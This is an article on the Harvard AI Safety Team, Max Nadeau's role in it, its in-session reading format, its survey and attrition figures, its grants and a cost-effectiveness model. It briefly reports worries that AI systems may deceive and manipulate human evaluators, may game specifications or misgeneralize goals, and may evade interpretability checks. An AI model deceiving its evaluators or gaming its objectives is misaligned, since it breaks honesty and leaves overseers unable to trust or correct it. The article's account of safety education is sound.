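# Max Nadeau and the Harvard AI Safety Team: how students built an AI alignment group

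## Max Nadeau's part in the Harvard AI Safety Team

The Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) is a student group that introduces Harvard students to research on making artificial intelligence safe and tries to help some of them start careers in it. Alexander (Xander) Davies founded it in spring 2022, when he was an undergraduate. Max Nadeau, a computer science student who graduated with Davies in the class of 2023, became its deputy director and later went to work for a large philanthropic funder of AI safety research. The group now calls itself the AI Safety Student Team (AISST).

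Much of this research concerns AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Modern AI systems learn their behaviour from data and feedback rather than from instructions engineers write line by line, so a system can do well in training and still have learned something other than what its makers wanted. People who work on alignment worry most about this happening in systems much more capable than today's.

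Field-building is the work of bringing people into a research field and training them. The usual argument for it is that recruiting others multiplies what one person can achieve. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal (2026) argues that someone who draws an equally talented friend into the field for life has nearly doubled what they could have achieved alone. She acknowledges that this depends on how good the person's own research would have been and how easily talented people can be persuaded. Bergal is not a neutral party, since she makes grants for this kind of work at Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy).

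For a full semester before HAIST existed, Harvard students did outreach on existential risks, which are threats that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Many people in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where their money and careers will do the most good, focus on these risks and consider advanced AI one of the most important. The students handed out *The Precipice*, a book on the subject by the philosopher Toby Ord, ran reading groups and held weekly dinners. Gabriel Wu, who later directed HAIST and now works on alignment at OpenAI, told Bergal that he received the book as a freshman and joined a group of seven to ten people who met every week in a dining hall to talk about existential risk.

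### How the group began

Davies told the student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, that he had started doing machine-learning research and through it encountered arguments that powerful AI systems might endanger humanity. He wanted the intellectual community he had lacked when he first became interested. So in spring 2022 he and his fellow organizers wrote individually to people they already knew were interested in AI safety, and nearly all of them joined.

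The organizers chose not to work inside the effective altruism group because they thought a separate club could have a narrower mission and a different pitch, and could take in people with other motives. For example, a student who is fascinated by neural networks but finds moral philosophy tedious might never go to an effective altruism meeting.

They also decided to focus on research, and kept the website and weekly meetings heavy on technical material and light on general talk of extinction. One reason was practical, since students who read and do research gain skills and credibility that help them get jobs. Another was mood, since a group is better to be in when its members are working on a frightening problem rather than just talking about it. They openly acknowledged that presenting HAIST as a research group, and playing down the outreach and training, helped to attract members. The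 organizers still recommended this approach at the end of the year in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022), where they advised other groups to pitch alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem that also matters a great deal.

After three months HAIST had about 15 active members, and Davies reported that nearly all of them were seriously considering careers in AI safety. The organizers had admitted people roughly on the basis of whether they were considering a career in alignment, so the figure reflects whom they let in and is little evidence of whether the group changed anyone's mind. Davies gave much of the credit to the previous semester of outreach, which had produced the people he could invite. HAIST separated itself from effective altruism much more in its message than in its membership.

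The students who run the group today have moved somewhat away from the founders' approach. The AI Safety Student Team at Harvard says on its website that its mission is to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, and immediately mentions AI-designed weapons, human disempowerment and systems that might try to defeat humanity. Its members also include policy researchers, whereas the founders had focused on technical careers. Perhaps extinction is a less off-putting topic than it was in early 2022. The students can now quote a statement, signed by hundreds of AI experts and public figures, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

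### From guest lecturer to deputy director

Nadeau was not HAIST's founder and had only a minor part in its first months. He was one of five people who gave a guest lecture and one of nine who commented on a draft of the public announcement. He was not among the three people without whom, according to Davies, HAIST would not have happened.

Nadeau had written *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* with Stephen Casper, a recent Harvard graduate who had moved to MIT and who also joined HAIST. The Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT lists the paper among its work for 2022. An adversary, in this sense, is an image altered to fool a classifier. If the alteration is a recognizable feature rather than noise, it reveals something about what the classifier has learned.

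Bergal has published an account of how Nadeau got this far. The AI model Claude summarized it from what he told her, and she lightly edited the summary. In high school he became convinced that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it was important for this to go well, but he did not know that anyone was working on it. At college he got to know Casper and learned practical machine learning. Another contact led to an invitation to Impact Generator, a small workshop series in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2022. There he met Tao Lin, who offered him a place as a teaching assistant at a machine-learning bootcamp run by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization in Berkeley. He had three weeks to learn the material. He expected to be in California for three days but stayed for six weeks. The teaching turned into an internship, and he took a semester off to do it.

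By October 2022 Nadeau was recruiting for Redwood. He wrote *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)* (2022) with Xander Davies and Redwood's Buck Shlegeris and Nate Thomas. It invited 30 to 50 people to Berkeley that winter for at least a month, and Redwood would pay for their housing, travel and time. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by finding the internal parts that do it.

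Redwood's best example at the time came from GPT-2-small, an early, small language model. Given a sentence in which Bob and Alice go to a store and Alice gives an apple to somebody, the model supplies "Bob". Redwood's researchers had worked out which of the model's attention heads (components that move information between words) were involved and what each one contributed. When they disabled this circuit of heads, the model still did the task almost as well, because other heads changed their behaviour to compensate, for reasons the researchers did not know.

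With results this hard to interpret, a large group of newcomers could easily produce many explanations that were merely plausible. REMIX therefore used a method called causal scrubbing, in which a researcher states precisely which parts of a model are supposed to matter and an algorithm derives a large set of tests from that statement. The tests can refute an explanation but never confirm it. Participants had to put all their serious results through causal scrubbing before internal review, and Nadeau and colleagues thought this shared standard of evidence made it feasible for dozens of people to work in parallel.

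Shlegeris guessed that the research would be worth doing, but he saw strong reasons for scepticism and said that the decision to go ahead rested partly on "boring, capacity-building considerations", such as training people. He also worried about what he called streetlight interpretability. The team had picked behaviours that it expected to be easy to explain, but most of what language models do may come from many small correlations, with no neat circuit behind it.

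The same two students were involved in both REMIX, a research programme partly justified as field-building, and HAIST, a field-building group that emphasised research. Applicants to REMIX did not need to be sure that they wanted to do alignment research, or to care about effective altruism. At least one person, Wu, went from HAIST to REMIX that winter. He told Bergal that students at HAIST had made this much more likely by pressing him to apply for things.

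At about the same time, Nadeau was one of eight authors of the *Update*, the group's longest account of itself, which covers the autumn of 2022 at Harvard and at its sister group, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA). The *Update* uses "we" throughout and never credits a particular programme to Nadeau, though it does credit others. Sam Marks organized the introductory fellowship (a selective reading group for newcomers, not a paid post), Oam Patel the research fellowship, and Trevor Levin and Kuhan Jeyapragasan the retreats. Davies did most of the work on the wording of emails. More than a dozen organizers were putting in over ten hours a week, so the lack of a credit doesn't show that Nadeau was idle. But nobody can fairly attribute any one of the *Update*'s lessons to him, and little of what the group published is individually his.

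By March 2023 he was deputy director, with Davies as director. The Harvard Crimson reported that the team had 35 members from Harvard and MIT, with about 50 more students in the fellowship. Members' research projects included developing new ways to detect anomalous behaviour by AI systems and trying to locate the components responsible for specific behaviours, which was similar to REMIX's work.

### What he told the Crimson

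The Crimson article contains the clearest public statements Nadeau made while helping to lead the group. He made most of them jointly with Davies.

In their joint statement, the two students wrote that AI systems were becoming more powerful and economically useful faster than people were learning to understand them and make them reliable. They cited observable failures in 2023, when the most advanced systems confidently asserted falsehoods, responded maliciously to users, and wrote insecure code without their users noticing. They warned that more powerful systems may learn to "deceive and manipulate human evaluators".

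Developers train many systems on human ratings of their answers. Raters can only reward what looks good to them, so an answer that successfully misleads them earns the same reward as one that deserves it. This kind of training therefore does not discourage a system from misleading raters if it is able to. In a mild version of this problem, the user approves of the insecure code because its flaw is hard to see.

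This worry also motivated Nadeau's technical work. He and his colleagues had written that they hoped interpretability would one day let researchers distinguish between two systems that behave identically in training, one helpful "for the right reasons" and the other deceiving its makers. Later in 2023, he co-wrote *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper about training on human judgements, with 31 others, including Casper and Davies, who were listed first, and Marks.

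Writing to the newspaper in his own name, Nadeau argued that economic or military competition between the organizations building powerful AI may create a "race to the bottom" in which they deploy dangerous models early to stay ahead. He added that this could happen even though many leaders of the top companies acknowledge very high levels of risk from future systems. A company that understands the risk and would prefer to wait may still release its model if it expects a rival to release one anyway, and the rival may be reasoning in the same way.

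Nadeau's remark to the student newspaper was short, and he described something that may happen without citing a case. Others voiced similar concerns. In the same article, Casper hoped to keep technology from outpacing research and governance, and today's AI Safety Student Team at Harvard names economic incentives and geopolitics as obstacles to coordinating on responsible development. The remark is therefore good evidence of what people in the group believed, but weaker evidence of anything distinctive in Nadeau's thinking.

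### Later work and remarks

Open Philanthropy hired Nadeau in October 2023 as a Program Associate in technical AI safety. Ajeya Cotra, whom he had got to know during his internship at Redwood, made the offer. She now works at the evaluation organization METR, which says she led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety programme in 2024. By early 2026, Open Philanthropy had been renamed Coefficient Giving, and Nadeau was an Associate Program Officer there. Its short biography of him mentions "educational and residency programs" for people entering the field but does not name HAIST or REMIX.

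Two weeks into the job, Nadeau posted on the Effective Altruism Forum questions he had wanted answered before accepting it. He asked how a grantmaker's career compares with a researcher's, which yields papers and degrees. He also asked whether safety research is so much easier inside the big AI companies that the outside research his new employer funded might not matter much.

He has since co-written the funder's call for technical safety proposals, with about $40 million planned over five months and 21 research directions. Nadeau explained that the capacity-building team may instead fund things like reading groups and events. Good Ventures, a foundation that gives on the funder's advice, lists its support for the Harvard and MIT groups under capacity building, so his old club's funding is separate from the technical grants he works on.

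His only substantial later remark on the student community at Harvard is in Bergal's essay. Asked what had mattered most to his career, he first named the Impact Generator workshop, which he called "extremely random", and then his connection with the AI safety community at Harvard. That connection took him from a vague sense that he might want to work on AI safety to "oh, there are already people working on this issue". He called it "really counterfactual", meaning that things would have gone differently without it.

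Bergal says that she cherry-picked her examples to some extent, and Nadeau is her colleague. Nadeau also speaks of an existing community and does not mention HAIST. He was already giving a guest lecture in the club's first semester, so he may well be thinking of the looser circle that preceded it. Wu, who arrived as a freshman and stayed to run the group, told Bergal that the existence of HAIST itself was a big part of how he came to work on alignment.

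## The reading groups and the introductory curriculum

HAIST started as a reading group with no required reading beforehand. In its first semester, spring 2022, members met on Mondays from 5:30 to 7:30 p.m. They ate dinner and chatted, read the week's material together in silence, and then discussed it. Reading took up about half of the meeting, and the organizers printed most of the texts.

Davies had practical reasons for this. Busy students could come without preparing, an organizer could plan a meeting just by picking something to read, and nobody in the discussion was pretending to have done the reading. He also enjoyed sitting in a roomful of students quietly reading about alignment.

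The material was demanding and included overviews of the field and research on the inner workings of transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Members also covered GridWorlds, a set of simple grid-shaped environments for testing whether an AI agent behaves safely, and eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Guest lecturers, including Nadeau, spoke at some meetings. Davies thought the lecturers' main value was showing newer members that people who work on AI safety really exist.

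The organizers admitted people who were considering a career in alignment, so members took the subject seriously but varied a lot in how much they knew. Davies wasn't very worried about the uneven knowledge, since explaining a difficult idea to an interested newcomer is a useful exercise. He advised other groups to set a similar bar for admission, even if it left them with only about five people.

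It's hard to say how much the format contributed to the good attendance, because Davies also messaged most members before most meetings, especially those he thought might not come, and took care with the food and the room. He guessed that the choice of readings mattered less than having everyone together, though he doubted the meetings would have worked without a few people who already knew the field.

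### Adapting AGI Safety Fundamentals

Newcomers needed more structure than this. For the introductory fellowship in autumn 2022, Sam Marks and the other organizers started from AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), a curriculum by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. The first half of Ngo's course covers reasons to worry about AGI, and the second half covers technical proposals for making it safe. The organizers thought that a curriculum they wrote from scratch would have been much worse.

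In 2021, 168 people around the world took the course. After an introduction to machine learning, they spent about two hours a week reading at home and then an hour and a half discussing the texts in groups of about five. The readings and discussions lasted seven weeks and were followed by an optional four-week project.

HAIST and MAIA moved all the required reading into the meetings, which they lengthened to two hours. They chose shorter texts, most of which took 20 minutes or less to read. They dropped the projects and some topics, including AI governance (the laws, policies and institutions that might control AI) and inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what someone wants from how they behave.

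The organizers first extended the course to ten weeks, then planned to publish a nine-week version. The version that appeared on the AGISF website, after Ngo helped revise it, had eight meetings. Attending them all would bring a fellow's total time on the course to 16 hours, compared with about 25 hours for seven weeks of the 2021 version, including reading at home. If fellows read for half of each meeting, most of the difference is in reading time.

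The fellowship's 13 groups met on different days, so the organizers could see how the groups that met early in the week responded to a reading. If people weren't getting much out of it, the organizers looked for a clearer explanation of the same idea, or occasionally a different topic, before the later groups met. Sometimes they deliberately gave different groups different readings, according to the *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*. They reported no results from these comparisons, and with about ten people in a group they could probably have noticed only large differences. The choice of texts therefore rested mostly on the facilitators' judgement. Most of the facilitators were PhD students, and all but one of those who led reading groups that autumn had done research on their group's topic.

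In a typical meeting, everyone read one text, discussed it, and moved on to the next. The slower readers took about one and a half times as long as the faster ones. Facilitators at HAIST usually waited for the slowest reader and gave the others printed optional readings in the meantime. For a group with very slow readers, the organizers suggested starting the discussion before everyone had finished and encouraging those readers to look at future texts in advance.

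Facilitators also had to manage their time, since a long discussion of the first text could leave no time for the last. The organizers recommended setting a time limit for each discussion beforehand and cutting it off if necessary. But they also told facilitators that a very productive discussion could be worth more than the next reading. A group might stop halfway through a long or difficult paper to discuss it.

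### Reading together or at home

Marks and Davies thought that reading in the meeting worked better than reading at home, which participants had done in an AGISF group that HAIST ran in spring 2022. Participants seemed to understand the texts better, perhaps because they weren't rushing through them just before the session, or because they could immediately ask a facilitator about anything confusing. Discussions were better and people had more energy, even though the meetings were longer.

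These are the impressions of two people who had designed the new format, and nobody tested it by randomly assigning some groups to read at home. The autumn programme differed from the spring one in other ways, and Marks and Davies acknowledged that good facilitators, smooth logistics and selective admission had seemed important too.

The best evidence against the format comes from an effective altruism group that copied it for its own introductory course. About 40 people took part over two rounds. They alternated between reading and talking about every 20 minutes, for about an hour of each. Afterwards, the organizer tentatively guessed that reading at home was probably better for that course.

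One reason was that the first four sessions of the standard effective altruism course had around 300 pages of required reading, far more than anyone can read in four hours. Participants who read at home may also follow links from one article to another. Removing the homework didn't do much for attendance, since people found other reasons to skip sessions. The facilitators tended to prefer reading at home because they disliked interrupting a good discussion for more reading. Participants who read in the session wished for more time to talk, while those with homework often hadn't done it and wished they could read in the session.

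The contradiction is smaller than it seems because the same organizer recommended in-session reading for technical material, which people understand better if they can discuss it immediately. The organizer gave a weekly AGISF course for newcomers as an example. An essay on charitable giving is easier to remember until the evening's discussion than a paper on neural networks. The organizer made an exception for motivated people who already know the subject and can handle difficult texts at home.

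In a 2024 poll described in the guide *AI Safety University Organizing*, organizers of AI safety groups sided with HAIST in backing in-session reading, by nine votes to two, although many groups didn't practise it. However, an organizer at the University of Buenos Aires commented on the guide that most participants there read the material before class, though almost nobody did the exercises. The group now splits up at the start of each session so that those who have prepared can discuss open questions while the rest hear a short summary.

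### Who stayed, and what they said

More than 230 people applied to the autumn 2022 fellowship at Harvard and MIT, and about 130 enrolled. They included undergraduates, graduate students and postdocs in mathematics and computer science. By early December about 60 were still attending. One reader of the *Update* asked whether groups of ten were too big and had contributed to the drop in attendance.

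Those who answered the final survey gave the programme an average rating of 8.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. When asked how much they were considering a career in AI safety, they gave an average answer of 7.4, compared with 4.7 before the programme.

The two averages come from different sets of people, so the large gap between them may overstate how much participants changed their minds. About 45% answered the first survey and about 65% the last, and around 40% of participants dropped out in between. If only the people who stayed received the final survey, about 39 of every 100 who enrolled answered it. The fellows who found the course dull or the arguments unconvincing had probably left by then, which would also raise the 8.6.

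An invented example shows how much dropout can change a group's average. Suppose 100 people start a fellowship. Sixty are already keen on a career in AI safety and average 6.5, while the other 40 average 2.0, so the mean for the whole group is 4.7. If the 40 leave and nobody who stays changes their mind, the mean still rises by 1.8 points, to 6.5.

HAIST reported a gain of 2.7 points, so departures would explain two thirds of it in this made-up case. The real share could be larger or smaller. Marks and Davies said that selection probably caused part of the rise. They could have got a better estimate by comparing the answers of people who completed both surveys, but they would also have needed a similar group of students who didn't take the course to tell how much of the change the course caused.

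If 60 of 130 people were still attending, then 54% had left, well above the 40% attrition figure. The two figures may cover different groups. The 130 people were at both universities, whereas Marks and Davies presented the survey as feedback on HAIST's reading groups. MAIA lost a larger share of its participants than HAIST did.

Students at the University of British Columbia ran a similar check on their own introductory programme and found much less change. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh describe asking participants after the first and last sessions whether they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The 22 answers after the first session and the 16 after the last differed only slightly. Josh had expected good arguments to be enough to change many students' plans, and was surprised.

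This question was more demanding than HAIST's, since a student can seriously consider a career without intending to pursue it. The first poll also came after a session had taken place, so it would have missed any immediate effect. But the Canadian numbers barely moved, even though departures should have raised them too, unless the keener students were the ones who left. There were too few answers to conclude much from this, but HAIST's survey is also weak evidence that a reading group changes people's career goals.

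### Which topics should come first

Many fellows told the organizers that their favourite part was the recent work on interpretability. It came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many participants had dropped out. The organizers listed this timing among their mistakes and said they were looking for ways to introduce technical material earlier.

There is a case for teaching technical skills later in the curriculum. In the comments on the *Update*, an organizer of a new AI safety group at the University of Southern California asked about ML Safety Scholars, a course with coding projects and published machine-learning papers. The group had combined it with AGISF, and its members seemed to prefer the coding assignments. One of HAIST's organizers replied that they probably should have considered the course, but warned that a programme about AI attracts many people who are excited about the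 technology and don't much care whether it is safe. Because AGISF begins with several weeks on safety, these people can lose interest and leave before anyone has spent time teaching them technical skills.

The worry is that some of those students will go into capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer. The HAIST organizer wasn't very concerned that AGISF's technical readings would help them do that. A course that teaches people to build and train models is riskier. But the organizer also saw value in reaching people who would otherwise have gone into capabilities work, since some of them might change their minds.

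So the dropouts could mean that the course failed or that it worked as intended, depending on who left. A talented student who cared about safety but got bored waiting for the material on neural networks is a loss, while someone who only ever wanted to learn about AI may not be. The feedback on favourite topics isn't enough to tell which happened, because students who had left by week six never saw the interpretability material and couldn't say whether it would have kept them.

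The organizer in Southern California also had the opposite problem. The coding was popular, but a good number of members still didn't believe AGI posed an existential risk, so the group planned to add more discussion of the arguments. In *I made an AI safety fellowship. What I wish I knew*, another university organizer recommends spending the whole first week on why AI safety matters, since many participants join out of a general interest in AI and the standard readings are too quick to assume they are already concerned.

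A course can also start with topics that are both technical and about safety. The fellows' other favourites in 2022 were specification gaming, in which a system meets its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted, and goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but produces unwanted behaviour in new situations. Someone who finds neither topic interesting will probably not enjoy alignment research.

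### The curricula in 2025 and 2026

MAIA's current course goes some way towards this compromise. Its summer syllabus, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), starts with a week on how fast AI is improving. The second week covers outer alignment, which means giving a system an objective that matches what people want, and includes specification gaming. The third covers inner alignment, or whether the system learns that objective, and includes goal misgeneralization. The course then covers how AI could cause a catastrophe, followed by methods for supervising and controlling systems that people may not be able to trust.

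The course covers interpretability in week six of eight, proportionally about as late as in 2022, when it came in week seven of ten. But fellows now read technical research before then. The core texts on MAIA's *Week 2* reading list include a 2024 paper on how training with human feedback can teach language models to mislead people, a danger Davies and Nadeau had raised in the Crimson. The paper Nadeau co-wrote on the limitations of such training is recommended reading for the same week.

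The material on interpretability has also become more sceptical. According to MAIA's *Week 6* outline, fellows learn how researchers trace a model's internal steps, then finish with an argument by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda that these methods will never reliably catch a deceptive AI and should be only one safeguard among several. Fellows must be able to make the best case for each side. In 2022 the organizers gave *Toy Models of Superposition* as an example of a text long or hard enough to need a break in the middle. It is now optional reading.

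MAIA has put governance back in its curriculum, with a week on liability law, export controls and the regulation of computing power, and the curriculum ends with a week on careers. AISST's technical fellowship at Harvard doesn't discuss governance, but students can take a separate policy course instead or as well. The policy readings still follow the rule about short texts. In the summer 2025 syllabus, AISST (2025) listed expected reading times for some items, such as five minutes for a report's executive summary, and told fellows to watch only the first 12 and a half minutes of a video on neural networks.

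The groups also expect different levels of experience from applicants. AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* is for people who already know the basics of machine learning. A hundred or more people apply each semester, and AISST has in the past accepted around half of them. MAIA prefers applicants with experience but doesn't require any, and offers material for learning the basics on their own. According to MAIA's *Get Involved* page, its sections in autumn 2026 have about ten fellows, as they did in 2022, but each has two facilitators. Both courses last eight weeks, with a free meal at every meeting and no homework.

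In 2022, Marks and Davies said they didn't know whether silent reading would work over video. When AISST offered an online option in summer 2025, it shortened the meetings to an hour and asked people to read for about an hour beforehand. MAIA also runs its summer course online, with about six people in a section, but still assigns no outside work.

The Harvard format was easy for other students to copy because the adapted curriculum was public and the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) pointed university groups to it. At Brown, BAIST's eight-week technical course in autumn 2024 combined an hour of reading with an hour of discussion, and the group planned the same format for its policy course in spring 2026. Oxford's group, OAISI (2025), ran a six-week version in groups of five to eight, and participants did all the reading during the session.

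Some of this was direct borrowing. CAIAC's *Technical Fellowship* describes Columbia's course in terms that match AISST's almost word for word in places, including the advice for applicants who have already read all the material. At Berkeley, BASIS credits Harvard's group as a source for its policy syllabus. The spread of the format shows that organizers find it convenient, and perhaps that it suits students who won't do homework for a club. It adds little independent evidence that people learn more this way, because a new group that needs a course by September has good reason to use an existing one.

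## MIT AI Alignment, the shared programmes and their cost

At the start of autumn 2022, about 15 students from Harvard and MIT met weekly to read alignment papers. Three months later there were two organizations, HAIST and MAIA. Much of the growth came from the introductory fellowship, which had about 130 participants. The organizers had planned to spend more time on upskilling and research, but explained in the *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* that they got more strong applicants than they had expected.

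### What the two groups ran together

The two retreats that autumn drew 85 different people, including many of the keenest fellows, along with facilitators, research mentors, and guests from Redwood Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy. Several participants at each retreat said they were now significantly more likely to work on alignment or in a related field such as policy. The organizers thought the retreats were unusually effective, even compared with other retreats. But these participants were already keen, and people often feel more committed just after a weekend like that. Their actions afterwards are better evidence. Many got in touch about staying involved, and some helped to organize the groups.

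The research programme paired 20 undergraduates and graduate students with mentors in AI safety and governance. The organizers launched it late, at the end of October, so most students did little research that term. One organizer guessed that there were six to ten projects with one to three students each, and that almost none of the students had done research before. The same organizer thought the programme was mostly useful for building students' skills, and had told them in advance that some projects probably wouldn't be useful for alignment.

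Of the 15 people who started in two governance reading groups, 14 were still coming in December, whereas the introductory fellowship had lost more than half of its participants. The smaller size of the governance groups may have helped, as they had seven or eight people each, compared with about ten in the fellowship. The subject may also have helped, since people who sign up for a course on AI policy probably know what they want.

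At MIT, Eric Michaud started a reading group on the science of deep learning, which tries to explain how and why neural networks learn what they do. It had about eight active participants and generated research ideas, but was less successful at attracting newcomers, its original purpose. The Harvard and MIT groups also held a debate on the risks and benefits of research into training AI with human feedback, the subject of Nadeau's later paper.

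The organizers planned a machine-learning bootcamp in January 2023 for students who were interested in AI safety but had little technical experience. It would follow a curriculum from Redwood Research, whose own bootcamp had brought Nadeau to California. The organizers' partner was a new non-profit, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI). Kuhan Jeyapragasan, Trevor Levin, Xander Davies and a fourth organizer, Alexandra, founded CBAI; Nadeau was not a founder. *Announcing the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* gives its purpose as increasing the number of talented researchers working on risks from AI.

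The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative is now the fiscal sponsor of both student groups, meaning it receives and manages grants on their behalf. It also gives them administrative support.

### Why MIT lost more people

MAIA's programmes lost a significantly larger share of their participants than HAIST's. The *Update* gives no separate figures, so the difference can only be estimated roughly. About 70 of the 130 fellows had left by December. If the 40% attrition Marks and Davies reported was Harvard's alone, and each university enrolled 65 fellows, Harvard would have lost 26 people and MIT 44, or about two thirds of its fellows. The even split is a guess. If one university enrolled 50 and the other 80, MIT would have lost about 63% or 76% of its fellows, depending on which university enrolled more.

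The organizers said they were still figuring out the reasons, but suggested four possible ones. MAIA had no office and met in classrooms across MIT, while HAIST held almost all of its meetings in one convenient place. MAIA's programmes also started later in the term. Fewer groups of friends took part together at MIT, and students there might particularly dislike reading groups.

Nobody tested these causes separately. HAIST had the office, the earlier start and the groups of friends all at once, so comparing the two universities can't show which of these advantages kept people coming. HAIST also had weekly meetings for existing members, whereas MAIA neglected advanced meetings until late in the term. The organizers thought this had stopped MAIA from forming as strong a community as HAIST's. They planned to address all four suggested causes the next semester, which was a sensible way to try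 to keep members but wouldn't show which cause had been responsible for the losses.

The supposed dislike of reading groups is probably the least convincing of the four explanations. Members of Michaud's reading group at MIT liked it, although they were more experienced, and MAIA still teaches its introductory course in this format four years later. The office is a more plausible explanation. HAIST's members worked and socialized there by default, and newcomers met them at weekly socials, so a fellow had several reasons to come back besides the readings.

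### The grants

The offices were expensive for student clubs. In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to rent and refurbish a temporary office for HAIST for one year. The Harvard Crimson counted 35 members and roughly 50 fellows the following March, so the grant comes to about $2,900 a person.

The funder's programme on potential risks from advanced AI, now called Navigating Transformative AI, paid for the first office. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism* page, which reproduces the funder's record, dates the grant to August 2022. Later grants came from a programme, now called Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, for "growing and empowering the community" of people trying to reduce global catastrophic risks. In the table, "probably" marks details inferred from the wording of other grants.

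| Date | Sum | Purpose | Programme | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | $250,000 | Temporary HAIST office for one year, through the Centre for Effective Altruism | Potential risks from advanced AI | Open Philanthropy; Longterm Wiki |
| January 2023 | $284,629 (two grants) | Bootcamps in Berkeley and Cambridge, plus a student research programme at Harvard and MIT. Also covered other work | Capacity building | Open Philanthropy; Longterm Wiki |
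| Probably 2023 | $387,741 | CBAI's outreach and education, including both student groups. Also covered other work | Probably capacity building | Open Philanthropy |
| Probably 2023 | $143,751 | Office for MAIA | Capacity building | Open Philanthropy |
| Probably March 2023 | $151,678 | Office for HAIST | Capacity building | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2023 | $550,000 | Education and outreach for Harvard students | Capacity building | Good Ventures |
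| December 2023 | $612,470 | MAIA's operating costs and office | Capacity building | Good Ventures |
| October 2024 | $1,170,000 | Operating costs of AISST and MAIA | Capacity building | Good Ventures |
| May 2025 | $140,000 | Three-day conference on artificial general intelligence, run by AISST members with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center | Capacity building | Longterm Wiki |

The six grants that paid only for the two groups' offices and activities, from August 2022 to October 2024, total about $2.9 million. About $670,000 more went to the bootcamps and to CBAI's outreach, and the student groups received an unknown part of it.

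CBAI also received grants for projects well beyond the two clubs. Open Philanthropy gave $78,000 for a workshop for organizers of university AI groups (*Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative AI Research and Governance Workshop 2024*). Good Ventures gave $350,000 for CBAI's own summer fellowship, in which fellows work with established AI safety researchers (*Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative 2025 Summer Fellowship*).

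The three largest grants came after Open Philanthropy hired Nadeau to work on technical grants. None of the grant descriptions mentions him, and there is no evidence that he took part in any of these decisions.

The grants of November and December 2023 totalled $1.16 million, and the next grant, about a year later, was for almost exactly the same amount. If each round paid for one year, each group cost nearly $600,000 a year to run.

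### A model of what the money buys

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (July 2023) estimates what such a group achieves, using a model built for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit. It describes an expensive student group at a top university, "similar to HAIST, MAIA, or SAIA" (SAIA is Stanford's). The group is a hypothetical composite of real ones, so the result does not measure HAIST or MAIA itself.

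The model counts benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, or making AI systems hard to fool with manipulated inputs. The model weights other work relative to this standard. For example, an hour of a PhD student's time counts as a tenth of an hour of a scientist's, and an hour of a professor's counts as ten hours of a scientist's.

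The model adds up each participant's work over 60 years:

QARYs per participant = E × A × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) · r(t) · p(t) · d(t) · s(t) dt

E is how much the person's role counts compared with a scientist's, and A is their ability. The other terms change over time: h is the amount of research they do, r its relevance, p their productivity, d the discount for later work, and s the probability that they are still in AI. The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it.

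The simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. They graduate in two years and could then do research for 58 years, but each has only a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Without the programme, they would have worked on something irrelevant to safety. The gain is 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs, or 58 QARYs per $1 million.

For the student group, the model first keeps these assumptions and changes only the number of participants and the budget, which becomes $350,000. This gives 180 QARYs. At 1.16 QARYs per student, that implies about 155 new students, close to the number who enrolled in the fellowship at Harvard and MIT.

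The second step replaces the flat 2% with estimates of how many participants will get into a top PhD programme or find a research job, and how much each role is worth. The total falls slightly, to 170. Adding ability and relevance then raises it to 980, mainly because, in the model, the group steers people towards research that CAIS considers far more relevant. Allowing for productivity, people leaving AI and the lower value of later research cuts the total to 50, or about 140 QARYs per $1 million.

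By the same measure, funding a research scientist for a year yields 170 per $1 million, and funding a PhD student for five years yields 35. The student group's figure is therefore almost as high as the scientist's and four times the PhD student's. Undergraduate research stipends yield more than any of these, at 340, while CAIS's own discontinued summer course yields only 19.

The comparison with the scientist generously assumes that a funder finds someone ten times as able as the average researcher and moves them from irrelevant work to research on trojans, hidden triggers that make an AI system misbehave. CAIS rates trojan research ten times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness. One year's work is then worth 10 × 10 = 100 QARYs, which small deductions for timing and productivity reduce to 84. At a cost of $500,000, that is about 170 QARYs per $1 million. If the funder could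 find only a scientist of average ability, the figure would fall to 17, and the student group would look about eight times better than the scientist. One reader of the published code found ability set to one throughout and asked where the ten came from.

The model also discounts research by 20% for each year it is delayed, so research done ten years from now is worth only about 11% as much as research done today. In the simple example, this discount alone reduces each student's 58 years to just under three, and the programme's 11.6 QARYs to about 0.6.

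The argument for such a steep discount is that new research fields often grow exponentially. One more person makes a bigger difference to a field of three researchers than to a field of 300, and early researchers can influence what everyone else works on. CAIS considered even 30% plausible. Someone who thinks the most useful safety research will need more advanced AI systems could reasonably choose a much lower rate. The rate affects the student group's ranking because its PhD students will start research sooner than undergraduates or high-school students. Of the four student programmes compared, the group ranks first at very high rates and joint last at very low ones.

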